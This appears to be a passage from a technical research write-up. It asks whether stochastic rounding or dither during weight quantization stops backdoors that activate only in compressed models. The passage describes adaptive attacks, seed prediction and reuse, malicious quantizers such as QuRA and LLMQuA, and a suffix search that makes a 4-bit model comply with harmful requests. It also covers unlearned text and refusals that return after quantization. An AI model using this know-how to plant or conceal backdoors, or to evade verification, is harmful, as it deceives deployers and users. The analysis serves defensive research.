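Some evidence suggests that attackers find it hard to prepare for altered rounding. *Nearest Is Not Dearest* describes, in its supplement, a test of EFRAP against an attacker who knows that it reverses, or flips, selected roundings. This attacker trains a network to misbehave both under nearest rounding and when every rounding is flipped. The test used ResNet-18 with CIFAR10 pictures. Each cell gives the accuracy on ordinary pictures, followed by the attack success rate.

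| Rounding | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| None (full precision) | 93.3% / 0.8% | 93.3% / 0.8% |
| Nearest | 93.4% / 100.0% | 88.4% / 100.0% |
| All roundings flipped | 92.1% / 98.6% | 41.4% / 99.9% |
| EFRAP | 92.2% / 1.7% | 92.4% / 1.1% |

At 8 bits, the attacker succeeded under both of the roundings used in training but failed against EFRAP. EFRAP usually flips between 1% and 40% of the roundings in a layer, so the weights it produces resemble neither of the rounded versions used in training. The low 4-bit accuracy with every rounding flipped is unsurprising, because flipping them all multiplies the mean squared rounding error by seven if weights are spread evenly within their steps.

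Two further attacks came closer to averaging over random rounding. In one, the attacker randomly flipped roundings at every training step, at rates from 1% to 40%. In the other, the attacker repeatedly ran EFRAP during training and trained against its output. Neither worked in several attempts with different settings. The resulting networks either lost the hidden behaviour under EFRAP or classified ordinary pictures badly, usually with accuracy below 20%. EFRAP's designers suggest that the rounding changed too much from step to step for training to settle on a direction.

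This is the most direct evidence that training against unpredictable rounding is difficult, but it does not measure the security of stochastic rounding. The final test was always against EFRAP, and the paper gives no success rates for the attack under fresh random flips. Random flipping also differs from stochastic rounding, which rarely moves a weight that is almost on an allowed value. Stochastic rounding therefore damages accuracy less for the same number of flips, which could make the attacker's training easier.

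Computing time also limited the attacker who trained against EFRAP. One run of the defence took about seven minutes, so running it at every training step would have taken nearly 190 days on one graphics processor, compared with 1.5 hours for the original attack. The attacker instead ran a shortened version every 50 steps. Stochastic rounding gives the deployer no such protection, because a fresh draw takes little more computation than nearest rounding.

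Tests on one network design and one set of small pictures cannot support a conclusion about language models either. A language model has hundreds of times as many weights, which gives an attacker more freedom, and image and language models already respond differently to Gaussian noise. The history of adversarial examples also shows that a failed attack by a defence's own designers is weak evidence that the defence works, and the EFRAP paper leaves stronger attacks to future work.

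*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a procedure that would make such a test more informative. The evaluator first fixes one random draw and confirms that the attack works against it, since an attack that fails even then is probably faulty. The evaluator then gradually restores the randomness and checks whether the success rate falls. For stochastic rounding, this would mean training a model against one known draw, then against more and more draws, and testing each version on draws not used in its training.

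## What randomness must stay secret, and for how long

Random rounding protects the deployer only if an attacker who can still change the weights cannot predict the random numbers. The seed must therefore stay secret until the weights are final. Disclosing it later does less damage, but anyone who knows the rounding errors can search for inputs that exploit them.

### A seed known in advance

Stochastic rounding can draw a random number r between 0 and 1 for each weight. A weight that lies a fraction p of the way up to the next allowed value rounds up if r is below p. Someone who knows r therefore knows that every weight between (k − 1 + r)Δ and (k + r)Δ rounds to kΔ, where k is a whole number and Δ is the step between allowed values. This interval is one step wide, as under nearest rounding, but its position depends on r.

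In the toy block, nearest rounding sends weights between 0.35 and 0.45 to 0.40. With r = 0.2, the interval runs from 0.32 to 0.42, and with r = 0.8 from 0.38 to 0.48. To hide the unwanted signal, the attacker has to place the seven free weights at least 0.20 in total below their rounded values. An attacker who knows r can place each weight up to (1 − r) × 0.10 below its rounded value. This limit averages half a step, the same as under nearest rounding. In this small block, about 98% of seeds, if known, let the attacker reach the 0.20 total. In a layer with thousands of weights, the differences between seeds average out, so the attack would work with almost any known seed.

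Subtractive dither fails in the same way. The deployed value always lies on a grid shifted by the dither u, so an attacker who knows u can work out which grid point each weight will map to. The theorem requires u to be independent of the weight, and an attacker who picks the weight after seeing u violates that condition.

The owner of a repository can upload new weights after publishing a model. A careful deployer would therefore compute a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, before drawing the seed. The deployer would then quantize only a file with that fingerprint.

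### Seeds and generators that an attacker can guess

Software often uses a fixed default seed, such as 0 or 42, so that repeated runs give the same result. If a quantization program did this, everyone who accepted the default would get the same draw, and the attacker could compute it before publishing the weights. A 16-bit seed is little better because it allows only 65,536 draws, few enough for the attacker to generate many of the resulting models and adjust the weights until an unusually large share misbehave.

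NIST (2026), the US standards institute, says the seed, the generator's internal state and the unpredictable data used to create the seed must stay secret. NIST's *Recommendation for RBG Constructions* (2025) requires a generator to start with 1.5 times as many random bits as its intended security level in bits, so a generator meant to resist 2¹²⁸ guesses needs 192.

Even 192 bits are far fewer than the billions of independent random numbers that the rounding theorems assume, but with a cryptographic generator this hardly matters. If an attacker could find weights that misbehaved noticeably more often when rounded with the generator's output than with true randomness, anyone could tell the two apart by rounding those weights and testing the model. Cryptographers design these generators so that no feasible test can do this. The probabilities in the theorems therefore hold almost unchanged,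 provided that the attacker doesn't know the seed and someone could feasibly test for the misbehaviour.

Common machine-learning software uses other generators. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023), NumPy uses PCG64 by default, and PyTorch uses Philox, whose designers weakened a cipher to make it faster. Both passed NIST's statistical tests, but those tests check for visible patterns, and a sequence without them can still be predictable to someone who knows how the software produces it.

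Dahiya and colleagues also studied an attacker who tampers with the random number generator. They changed PCG64 so that some negative values of Gaussian noise came out positive, and used it for randomized smoothing of an image classifier. This inflated the certified radius, the distance within which the classifier's answer is supposed to stay the same, by up to 81 times for one image. A milder version still inflated it by up to 18 times. NIST's tests reliably detected the milder version only with samples of more than 100,000 bits. The recommended minimum for the relevant tests is 100 bits.

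Similar tampering would bring back the aligned errors that dither removes. In the earlier example, 4,096 weights feed one output, with inputs of size 1 and a step of 0.001. Suppose every weight lies halfway between allowed values, and the tampering turns one in ten of the negative dither values positive. If the inputs all have the same sign, the output shifts by about 0.20 on average, twice the 99% bound for untampered stochastic rounding. This attacker has to compromise the deployer's software, which the attackers in the earlier experiments could not do, but the threat is still plausible. Dahiya and colleagues recall that the US National Security Agency promoted a generator with a hidden weakness, which one widely used cryptographic library then adopted as its default.

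They also point out that many machine-learning applications draw too many random numbers for cryptographic generators to be practical. This is less of a problem for stochastic rounding of weights, which the deployer does once per model.

### What leaks when a seed is used twice

Anyone who has both the original and the rounded weights learns something about the random numbers. If a weight with probability p = 0.6 of rounding up was rounded up, its random number r was below 0.6. If the deployer reuses the seed for another model, the same r is usually compared with a different p, which can narrow the range further.

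If the weights are spread evenly within their steps, then after m releases the range of values still possible for each r has an average width of 2/(m + 2). An attacker preparing the next model can avoid this uncertain part of the step. The attacker can then move a weight within the rest of the step, which averages Δm/(m + 2), without any risk of changing its rounded value.

| Earlier releases with the same seed | Average uncertainty about the rounding boundary | Average room to move a weight safely |
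|---|---|---|
| 0 | Δ | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67Δ | 0.33Δ |
| 2 | 0.50Δ | 0.50Δ |
| 10 | 0.17Δ | 0.83Δ |
| 100 | 0.02Δ | 0.98Δ |

After two releases, the attacker has regained half the room that nearest rounding offers. If a service quantizes any model that users submit, an attacker can learn the secret randomness much faster by submitting models with well-chosen weights. Each submission can halve the uncertainty for almost every weight at once, so ten submissions reduce it to about a thousandth of a quantization step.

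A short seed can leak completely in a single release. Each rounded weight reveals about 0.72 bits on average, so about 45 weights contain enough information to identify a 32-bit seed, and a computer can quickly try all four billion seeds. With subtractive dither, a longer seed does not help, because anyone who runs the model needs the seed to subtract the dither.

Researchers in digital watermarking met this problem earlier. Some of their methods hide a message in a picture or recording by rounding its values to a grid shifted by a secret dither. Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González (2008), in *Security of Lattice-Based Data Hiding Against the Watermarked-Only Attack*, measured security by how hard it is to estimate the secret key from several signals marked with it. *Defeating Lattice-Based Data Hiding Code via Decoding Security Hole* describes a practical attack that exploits the fact that,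 without noise, many values near the true dither also decode the message perfectly. These values form a convex region centred on the true dither, so an attacker who can locate the region can estimate the secret.

An attacker who publishes a model has the exact original of every weight. This puts them in a stronger position than the attacker in Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González's title, who sees only the marked signals.

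Every model and every new version needs a fresh seed. Continuing the sequence from an ordinary random number generator is not enough, because an attacker who recovers the generator's internal state can compute all later numbers.

### After the weights are final

Disclosing the seed after the attacker can no longer change the weights does not let anyone line up the rounding errors, but people can then choose inputs to match the errors, and the Hoeffding bound does not cover such inputs. Hiding the seed of a published compressed model does not prevent this, because anyone with the original weights can subtract them from the compressed weights to find the errors.

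In the example with 4,096 inputs, an ideal match would raise the shift from about 0.10 to 2.05. But in an honest model, a prompt controls a layer's inputs only indirectly, so an attacker may be unable to get close to 2.05.

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tried this on a language model that nobody had tampered with. They searched for a single 20-token string that, when added to a harmful request, would make the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B comply while the full-precision version refused. The search needed an exact copy of the rounded weights and took three hours on four graphics processors. On 426 requests not used in the search, the string widened the gap in compliance from 8.22 to 13.62 percentage points. Most of the change came from the full-precision model refusing more often, as compliance at 4 bits rose only from 44.13% to 46.24%.

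A cruder measure, based only on typical refusal phrases, gave a gap of 35.45 points. Agnihotri and colleagues explain that the added text mostly produced answers that sounded compliant but often contained nothing harmful. The attack therefore had a modest effect, but it was an early attempt with one model and ordinary rounding.

Image classifiers fared much worse. In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) altered pictures slightly so that the 8-bit version of a classifier got them wrong while the original still got them right. With access to both versions, they succeeded with 92.3% to 97% of pictures, depending on the network design. With only the compressed version, from which they had to reconstruct an approximate original, they succeeded with 71.1% to 96.2%. Without the weights of either version, they succeeded with 30.3% to 77.2%. Keeping the compressed weights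 on a private server therefore makes such attacks harder but does not prevent them.

Both experiments used honest models. An attacker who wrote the model could prepare it for inputs chosen after rounding. Suppose 4,096 pairs of equal weights feed one output, and each pair contributes the difference between its two weights, multiplied by an input of +1 or −1. At full precision, the output is zero for every input. If all the weights lie halfway between allowed values, stochastic rounding with Δ = 0.001 makes about half of the pairs unequal. For signs chosen before rounding, the output has a standard deviation of 0.045. An attacker who knows how each weight was rounded can choose the signs to match and raise the output to about 2.05. This calculation covers only one unit, and the attacker would still have to find a prompt that produces those signs in the layer.

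### Many deployers and many attempts

A small failure rate per draw adds up when many deployers quantize the same model independently.

| Chance that one draw misbehaves | At least one failure among 100 draws | At least one failure among 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

For a weighted sum, a theorem limits the error, and reducing the permitted failure rate from 1% to 0.01% raises the bound in the example only from 0.10 to 0.14. When the deployer has to rely on tests instead, the lower rate is much harder to establish, because showing a rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 draws without a failure.

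If one uploader quantizes the model for everyone, all the users share one random draw. With 100 users and a failure rate of 1%, the expected number of affected users is one, whether they share a draw or each make their own. But separate draws give a 63% chance that at least one user is affected, while a shared draw gives a 1% chance that all of them are. An attacker who needs only one victim, no matter who, benefits from separate draws.

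A single deployer faces the same problem if it draws new random numbers while the model is in service. A server that rounds the model afresh every week makes about 100 draws in two years. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which a classifier uses fresh randomness for every query and the attacker submits the same input repeatedly. If the classifier answers correctly with probability p, it withstands N attempts with probability pᴺ. With a fixed draw, repetition doesn't help the attacker, because the answer never changes. In their experiments with randomized smoothing, repeated attempts pushed the accuracy of the random version below that of a version with a fixed seed, even when each answer was a majority vote over 100 noisy copies.

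A fixed draw has its own drawback if the attacker knows it. Lucas and colleagues also tested a defence that adds noise to a picture and cleans it with a second model. It classified 88% of attacked pictures correctly with fresh noise each time, but 67% with a single fixed noise pattern that the attacker could optimize against. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and three patterns worked as well as fresh noise. A deployer with a private server might similarly keep a few secret roundings of a model and test each one thoroughly, but nobody appears to have tried this with quantized weights.

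### When someone else does the rounding

All of this assumes that whoever rounds the weights is honest. People who download a compressed model usually have to take that on trust. Egashira and colleagues counted more than 70,000 models in the k-quant formats on Hugging Face in 2025 and more than 100 million downloads through popular programs.

A malicious third party can add a backdoor during quantization without help from the model's author. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* describes one such attack, QuRA, in which tampered software takes a clean model and chooses whether to round each weight up or down. It favours directions that strengthen the model's response to a trigger with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The table gives results for three image classifiers on CIFAR10, one of them a transformer (ViT), and for BERT, an older language model, on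 judging whether film reviews are positive.

| Model | Bits | Accuracy, standard quantization | Accuracy, malicious rounding | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 91.6% | 91.4% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 92.1% | 88.9% | 35.1% |
| VGG-16 | 4 | 90.3% | 89.7% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16 | 8 | 91.1% | 90.5% | 61.3% |
| ViT | 4 | 96.4% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| ViT | 8 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
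| BERT | 4 | 85.3% | 84.9% | 100.0% |
| BERT | 8 | 85.9% | 85.1% | 99.2% |

The attack is usually weaker at 8 bits, where rounding up instead of down changes each weight less. *LLMQuA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to large language models. This attack reduced a model's content-moderation accuracy by up to 67.91% on samples that the model had previously classified correctly. In another test, the compressed model refused more than 90% of the targeted queries. LLMQuA distorts the quantized weights directly, so the attacker must control the whole quantization process, not only the rounding directions.

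Random rounding can make this kind of tampering harder to catch. Anyone who has the original model can repeat nearest rounding and compare the files. But stochastic rounding may legitimately round a weight that falls between two allowed values to either one, so a dishonest uploader can choose the directions and claim they were random.

The QuRA paper suggests checking whether the differences between the original and quantized weights look like ordinary rounding noise. This would catch an uploader who moved many weights away from allowed values they were almost on, since randomized rounding should rarely do that. It could miss an uploader who chose the rounding only for weights near the halfway point and kept the overall proportions right.

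Requiring every random number to come from a published seed is far more restrictive, because the uploader can only try different seeds instead of choosing individual rounding directions. In the example with 4,096 inputs, free choice of directions can shift the output by 2.05. Even if the uploader picks the best of a million seeds, the shift for a given input stays below 0.20 with 99% probability, only twice the bound for a single draw.

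An uploader who can choose the seed can produce any behaviour that appears reasonably often across draws. The tampered toy block signals in 16% of draws, so the uploader would find a bad seed after about six attempts on average. An uploader who works with the model's author can fix the seed first, and the author can then tailor the weights to it.

### Letting others check the draw

Goldwasser and colleagues considered the same problem for a backdoor that a dishonest trainer plants by tampering only with the random numbers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) has since provided working code for this construction. Publishing the random numbers afterwards does not expose the tampering, because no efficient test can distinguish them from correctly sampled ones. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The customer can supply the randomness,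 the trainer can prove that the sampling was correct, or several servers, at least one of which is honest, can generate the randomness together.

These remedies are easier to apply to rounding than to training, because rounding takes much less work to check. Anyone with the original model, the seed and the same software can round the weights again and compare the files, and one honest checker can do this for every user.

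The uploader could commit to a seed by publishing its hash before the model appears, then reveal the seed later. This stops the uploader from choosing a seed to suit the weights, but not from telling the model's author the seed in advance. A safer method is to wait until the weights are final, then have the uploader commit to one number, have someone independent publish another, and hash both to get the seed. The uploader still learns the seed first and could refuse to reveal its number if it dislikes the result, so abandoned attempts must be public.

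A public randomness beacon removes the need for a partner. It publishes a new random number at regular intervals, such as every minute. The seed could be a hash of the model file's fingerprint and the first beacon value published at least an hour after the model. The rule has to specify the moment exactly, because an uploader who could pick any minute of the day would have 1,440 attempts, enough for a 76% chance of finding a fault that appears in one draw in a thousand. Users also have to trust the beacon's operator, or a group of operators who produce the numbers jointly.

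The simplest public rule seeds the rounding with a hash of the model file alone. The author can compute the draw before publication but cannot easily design weights for it, because any change to the weights changes the seed. The author can still make trivial changes, round each version, and publish the worst one. For a trigger chosen beforehand, even 2⁸⁰ attempts would raise the 99% bound in the example only from 0.10 to about 0.35. However, finding a fault that appears in 1% of draws would take about 100 attempts.

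A deployer with a private server can draw a secret seed and log it so that an auditor can repeat the rounding later. The auditor cannot tell from the log how many other seeds the deployer tried, but a deployer who is also the user has little reason to choose one that lets a hidden behaviour survive.

| How the seed is chosen | Can the model's author prepare for it? | How many attempts are possible? | Who can check the rounding? |
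|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and deleted | Only with the rounding party's help | Unlimited, by the rounding party | Nobody |
| Secret and logged | Only with the rounding party's help | Unlimited, by the rounding party | An auditor with the log |
| Committed before publication, revealed later | Only with the rounding party's help | One, but chosen freely | Everyone, after the reveal |
| Joint draw after publication | No, if one party is honest | One, unless a party abandons the draw | Everyone |
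| Beacon value after publication | No, if the beacon is honest | One, if the rule fixes the time | Everyone |
| Hash of the model file | Only by trying many versions | As many as the author can afford | Everyone |

Software security increasingly relies on reproducible builds, where independent people produce identical files from the same source to detect tampering. They cannot do this for a compressed model if its rounding seed stays secret forever. A joint draw or a beacon resolves most of the conflict, because the seed does not exist until the weights are final and is public afterwards. People who publish compressed models lose little by revealing the seed, since users can compute the rounding errors anyway. Revealing it is riskier when the compressed model runs on a private server, because anyone with the original model could then reconstruct the compressed weights and use them to search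 for adversarial inputs.

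## Hidden behaviours that do not depend on precision

Drawing a secret rounding seed after the weights are final helps only against behaviour that rounding itself would bring out. Random rounding that preserves the model on average should also preserve an ordinary backdoor, along with the rest of the model's behaviour.

### Why the backdoor should survive

The original toy block totals 0.25 at full precision, so its unit signals. If this signal is a backdoor responding to its trigger, the backdoor survives stochastic rounding in 97.7% of draws. Rounding stops the signal only when all seven free weights round down, which happens in the other 2.3%.

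Larger units are even more reliable. In the example with 4,096 inputs, rounding shifts the output by no more than 0.10 in at least 99% of draws, so a backdoor unit still responds at least that often if its trigger pushes the total more than 0.10 past the threshold. An attacker can build in a much wider margin. A backdoor that needs exact arithmetic, such as the signature check described earlier, might be more fragile.

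Methods that pull the compressed model back towards the original, such as ReQOR, don't help either. The original also has the backdoor in this case, so a more accurate repair would reproduce the backdoor more closely.

### Backdoors after standard quantization

Two studies measured what compression does to ordinary backdoors. Both used standard rounding, so they bear on random rounding only indirectly.

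Pandey and Ye (2025, *Quantization Blindspots*) trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR10 and on a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They put a small white square in the corner of 10% of the training pictures and gave those pictures the same label. The networks learned to output that label whenever the square appeared.

| Pictures | Measure | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
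|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 90.8% | 90.8% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR10 | Attack success rate | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| Traffic signs | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| Traffic signs | Attack success rate | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

On CIFAR10, 4-bit rounding lowered the network's accuracy by 38 points but the backdoor's success rate by only 9. The 8-bit results are weaker evidence than they appear, because Pandey and Ye used PyTorch's dynamic quantization. By default, it rounds fully connected layers and skips convolutional ones, and a ResNet-18 has only one fully connected layer. Their 4-bit test rounded both kinds of layer.

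The results are more mixed for vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) compressed six backdoored models with bitsandbytes, a common quantization library. Four moderate content, and the trigger makes them rate an unsafe picture as safe. The other two read documents, and the trigger makes them give a fixed answer. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate and then, for pictures without the trigger, how often the model agreed with an untampered one at the same precision. ShieldGemma and QwenGuard appear twice because two AI agents edited their weights.

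| Backdoored model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, version 1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98% | 100% / at least 98% |
| ShieldGemma, version 2 | 100% / 100% | 3% / 89% | Rated every picture safe / 62% |
| QwenGuard, version 1 | 100% / 97% | Nearly all answers malformed / at most 5% | 0% / 98% |
| QwenGuard, version 2 | 100% / 97% | Nearly all answers malformed / at most 5% | All answers malformed / 0% |
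| PaliGemma | 100% / 97% | 0% / 39% | 96% / 74% |
| Qwen2-VL | 100% / 97% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 78% |

Standard rounding can remove an ordinary backdoor while leaving the model useful, at least on the 50 samples in each test. At 4 bits, QwenGuard's first version lost its backdoor and still agreed with the untampered model 98% of the time. ShieldGemma's second version came close to the same result at 8 bits. Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that quantization either leaves the backdoor intact or destroys the model's usefulness, and most of their table fits that conclusion, but these two results do not. A deployer who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell that the backdoor has been removed. The trigger can also still affect a model whose backdoor score is zero. At 4 bits, it corrupted every answer from Qwen2-VL without producing the attacker's text.

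Oddly, 8 bits often did more damage than 4. The untampered models worked at both precisions, so the edits must be responsible. Unusually large edited weights would explain this, because the library's 8-bit format uses one scale for a whole row of weights, while its 4-bit formats use one for each small block. If that is the cause, stochastic rounding might keep some backdoors that nearest rounding destroyed by setting small weights to zero.

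### Scanning before or after compression

Pandey and Ye also tried five published backdoor detection methods with standard settings. Four of them missed the backdoor even at full precision, so their later failures are not evidence about quantization. Only Neural Cleanse found it in both full-precision networks.

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change to the pictures that makes the network choose that class every time. A backdoor makes its target class easier to trigger, so that class should need an unusually small change. On CIFAR10 at full precision, the target class needed a change of size 215.6, against a median of 282.1. At 4 bits it needed 222.9, against a median of 246.1, and another class needed only 189.5, so the target no longer stood out. The method still worked on the 4-bit traffic-sign network.

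At 8 bits, the search failed on both datasets. On CIFAR10, it returned exactly 27.9 for all ten classes. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding creates flat regions and jumps that mislead the search. The identical values may instead mean that the search received no usable gradient from the 8-bit software, in which case the failure is little evidence about the network itself.

They advise scanning before quantizing, which any deployer with the full-precision weights can do. Neither this scan nor random rounding can replace the other. The scan misses precision-conditioned behaviour, which is absent at full precision. People who download only a compressed file can't scan the original.

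### Forgotten text that returns

Quantization can also bring back behaviour that nobody planted. Developers sometimes train a model to forget private or copyrighted text, a process called unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that much of the text returns when the model is quantized to 4 bits. Models unlearned with methods that also try to protect their other abilities retained, on average, 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

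The next table shows some of their results for the Harry Potter novels. The score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the book's text, with 100 for a perfect match.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | Not reported | 13.6 |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing other answers | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
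| Unlearned by negative preference optimization, with extra training on text to keep | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

The model that was never trained on the novels did not start reproducing them at 4 bits, so the unlearned models must still have contained the text. GPTQ and AWQ gave much the same results as nearest rounding in a similar test on news articles.

Zhang and colleagues explain that unlearning changes each weight very little, to protect the model's other abilities. Most weights therefore stay within the same rounding interval, and the quantized model is nearly the same as before unlearning. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, a 2026 paper, gives the same explanation. The finer step at 8 bits preserves more of the changes, so little of the unlearned text returns. Precision-conditioned attacks use the same rounding effect, but here it is unintended.

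### Why small changes disappear

That explanation is incomplete. Suppose every weight moves down by 1% of a step. If the weights are spread evenly within their steps, about 1% of them cross a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by a full step, so the total change is about the same as before rounding. Yuan and Yuan (2026) point out in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* that even nearest rounding should keep small changes on average if they are spread across many weights like this.

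They trace much of the problem to the unlearning software. Two widely used programs store weights during training in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose allowed values are further apart for larger numbers. A typical training step changes a weight by at most about 0.00001. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are 0.00006 apart, so nearest rounding discards the change, however often training repeats it. Near 0.001, they are only 0.000008 apart, so a change of 0.00001 is kept.

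As a result, 83% to 95% of the weights never changed. In one set of runs, 99% of the weights that did change were within 0.004 of zero, a range that some 4-bit formats round to zero or very close to it. To test this explanation, Yuan and Yuan trained a small model entirely in 32-bit arithmetic but let only 9.34% of its weights change. After 4-bit quantization, the probability it gave to the forgotten answers rose by 26.2 points when the trainable weights were the ones nearest zero. It fell by 0.9 points when they were chosen at random and by 1.5 points when they were the largest.

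The researchers then changed only how the software stored the weights while Llama-2-7B unlearned a set of news articles. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Storage during unlearning | Full precision | FP4 | 4-bit GPTQ, one scale per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, nearest rounding | 0.0 | 30.2 | 19.0 |
| 16 bits, stochastic rounding | 0.0 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 32 bits | 0.0 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
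| No unlearning | 57.0 | 46.8 | 43.1 |

Stochastic rounding and 32-bit storage both nearly eliminated the problem, because both let small changes reach all the weights. Even then, a cruder 4-bit method with one scale per row brought back a score of 17.4, compared with 24.6 for nearest-rounded storage, so the size of the changes matters too. Spreading the changes also lowered the model's score on knowledge it was meant to keep, from 40.9 to 36.6 at full precision.

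Safety training can disappear in the same way. Yuan and Yuan taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to refuse unsafe requests. With nearest-rounded storage, it refused 99.0% of them at full precision but 48.3% under FP4. With stochastically rounded storage, it refused 99.7% under FP4. They caution that the test measures whether the model keeps a refusal template, not whether it is safe in general.

Other researchers have changed the unlearning method instead. Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to selected parts of the model, which cut the 4-bit score in the table's last row from 66.0 to zero. With another unlearning method, the same approach reduced a measure of factual knowledge from 6.7 to zero. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports 4-bit scores of 5.8 on news and 0.9 on books, and *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning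 through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights such that models with nearby weights have also unlearned the text. That should help under random rounding as well, since random rounding also moves the model to a nearby point.

### One small change under both kinds of rounding

The final quantization was deterministic in all of these experiments. Yuan and Yuan used stochastic rounding during training, not in the deployer's quantization step. The effect of randomly rounding the finished model can still be worked out for one weight.

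In the GPTQ test with one scale per row, the interval that rounds to zero typically extended 0.0049 on either side of zero, so the step was about 0.010. Suppose unlearning lowers a weight from 0.0030 to 0.0029, about the size of change Yuan and Yuan measured.

| | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision weight | 0.0030 | 0.0029 | −0.0001 |
| After nearest rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
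| Chance that stochastic rounding gives 0.010 | 30% | 29% | −1 point |
| Average after stochastic rounding | 0.0030 | 0.0029 | −0.0001 |

Nearest rounding erases the change, and stochastic rounding keeps it on average. If both versions of the weight are rounded using the same random number, the results differ in only 1% of draws, but when they do, they differ by 0.010, a hundred times the original change.

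Stochastic rounding preserves the change to each weight on average, but the rounding noise in a single weight has a standard deviation of about 0.0045, or 45 times the change. About 2,000 such changes must push an output in the same direction to match the noise from those weights alone. A model with billions of weights may have enough of them, but we can't tell from this arithmetic whether the forgotten text would stay forgotten. A direct test would be to stochastically quantize the models whose text returned under nearest rounding, several times each, and measure the same scores.

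Stochastic rounding would keep small changes to the weights whether or not they are harmful. If someone installs an ordinary backdoor by slightly adjusting many weights, nearest rounding might happen to erase it, while stochastic rounding would preserve those adjustments on average.

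## What random rounding costs

Random rounding replaces a predictable error with noise, which either reduces the model's accuracy or requires more memory. Subtractive dither adds less noise than the alternatives, but it can make the model run more slowly.

### The extra error, counted in bits

If a model's weights are spread evenly within their steps, the average squared error is Δ²/12 under both nearest rounding and subtractive dither, and Δ²/6 under stochastic rounding.

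Adding one bit per weight roughly halves the step, which divides the squared error by four. Doubling the squared error is therefore equivalent to losing half a bit per weight, and tripling it is equivalent to losing log₄ 3, or about 0.8 bits.

| Method | Average squared error | Relative to nearest rounding | Loss in bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest rounding | Δ²/12 | 1 | 0 |
| Subtractive dither | Δ²/12 | 1 | 0 |
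| Stochastic rounding | Δ²/6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Triangular dither | Δ²/4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Gaussian noise of half a step, then nearest | Δ²/3 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Gaussian noise of σ = 0.001, then nearest, with Δ = 0.00075 | 1.86Δ² | 22 | 2.2 |

For a model with eight billion weights, an extra half bit per weight adds 0.5 gigabytes to the roughly 4 gigabytes used at 4 bits. Most formats allow only a whole number of bits per weight. In the simple integer format, moving from 4 bits to 5 divides the rounding step by 15/7, so stochastic rounding at 5 bits has less than half the squared error of nearest rounding at 4 bits. The smaller step also leaves an attacker less room.

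Triangular dither loses a little more precision than the table shows, because it needs a spare allowed value at each end of the range. Reserving two of the 15 integers in the 4-bit format makes the step 7/6 times as large, which loses another 0.2 bits and brings the total to about one bit. At 8 bits, the spare values cause almost no loss.

The last row describes the noise that stopped the attack on Phi-2 at 8 bits. Its error variance is about 11 times that of stochastic rounding at the same step, yet the model wrote working programs. Phi-2 should therefore lose little or no accuracy under 8-bit stochastic rounding. This prediction needs testing because Δ here is a mean over millions of intervals, and the blocks with the widest steps contribute most of the variance.

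The same reasoning is less reassuring at 4 bits. For Qwen2.5-3B under NF4, with a mean interval of 0.00701, stochastic rounding would have about 1.6 times the error variance of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.001 followed by rounding. In tests by Seo and colleagues, averaged over three formats, noise of that size lowered the model's MMLU score by 0.5 points and raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 2.0. Noise with σ = 0.01 destroyed the model, but its variance is about 13 times that of stochastic rounding. The error variance of stochastic rounding falls between a level that did little damage and one that destroyed the model, but is much closer to the first.

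### Accuracy after a random draw

In *Up or Down?*, Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of nearest and stochastic rounding. They rounded only the first layer of ResNet18, an image classifier, to 4 bits and measured accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Nearest rounding scored 52.29% and 100 stochastic draws averaged 52.06%, so the doubled squared error of stochastic rounding made no detectable difference on average.

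The draws varied widely, however, with a standard deviation of 5.52 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, one deployer in twenty would get a network with accuracy below 43%. But 48 of the 100 draws beat nearest rounding, and the best scored 63.06%. When Nagel and colleagues rounded every weight up, or every weight down, accuracy fell to 0.10%, the same as guessing. A large language model's draws may vary less, because errors can cancel across far more weights, but that layer is too unusual to support an estimate of how much less.

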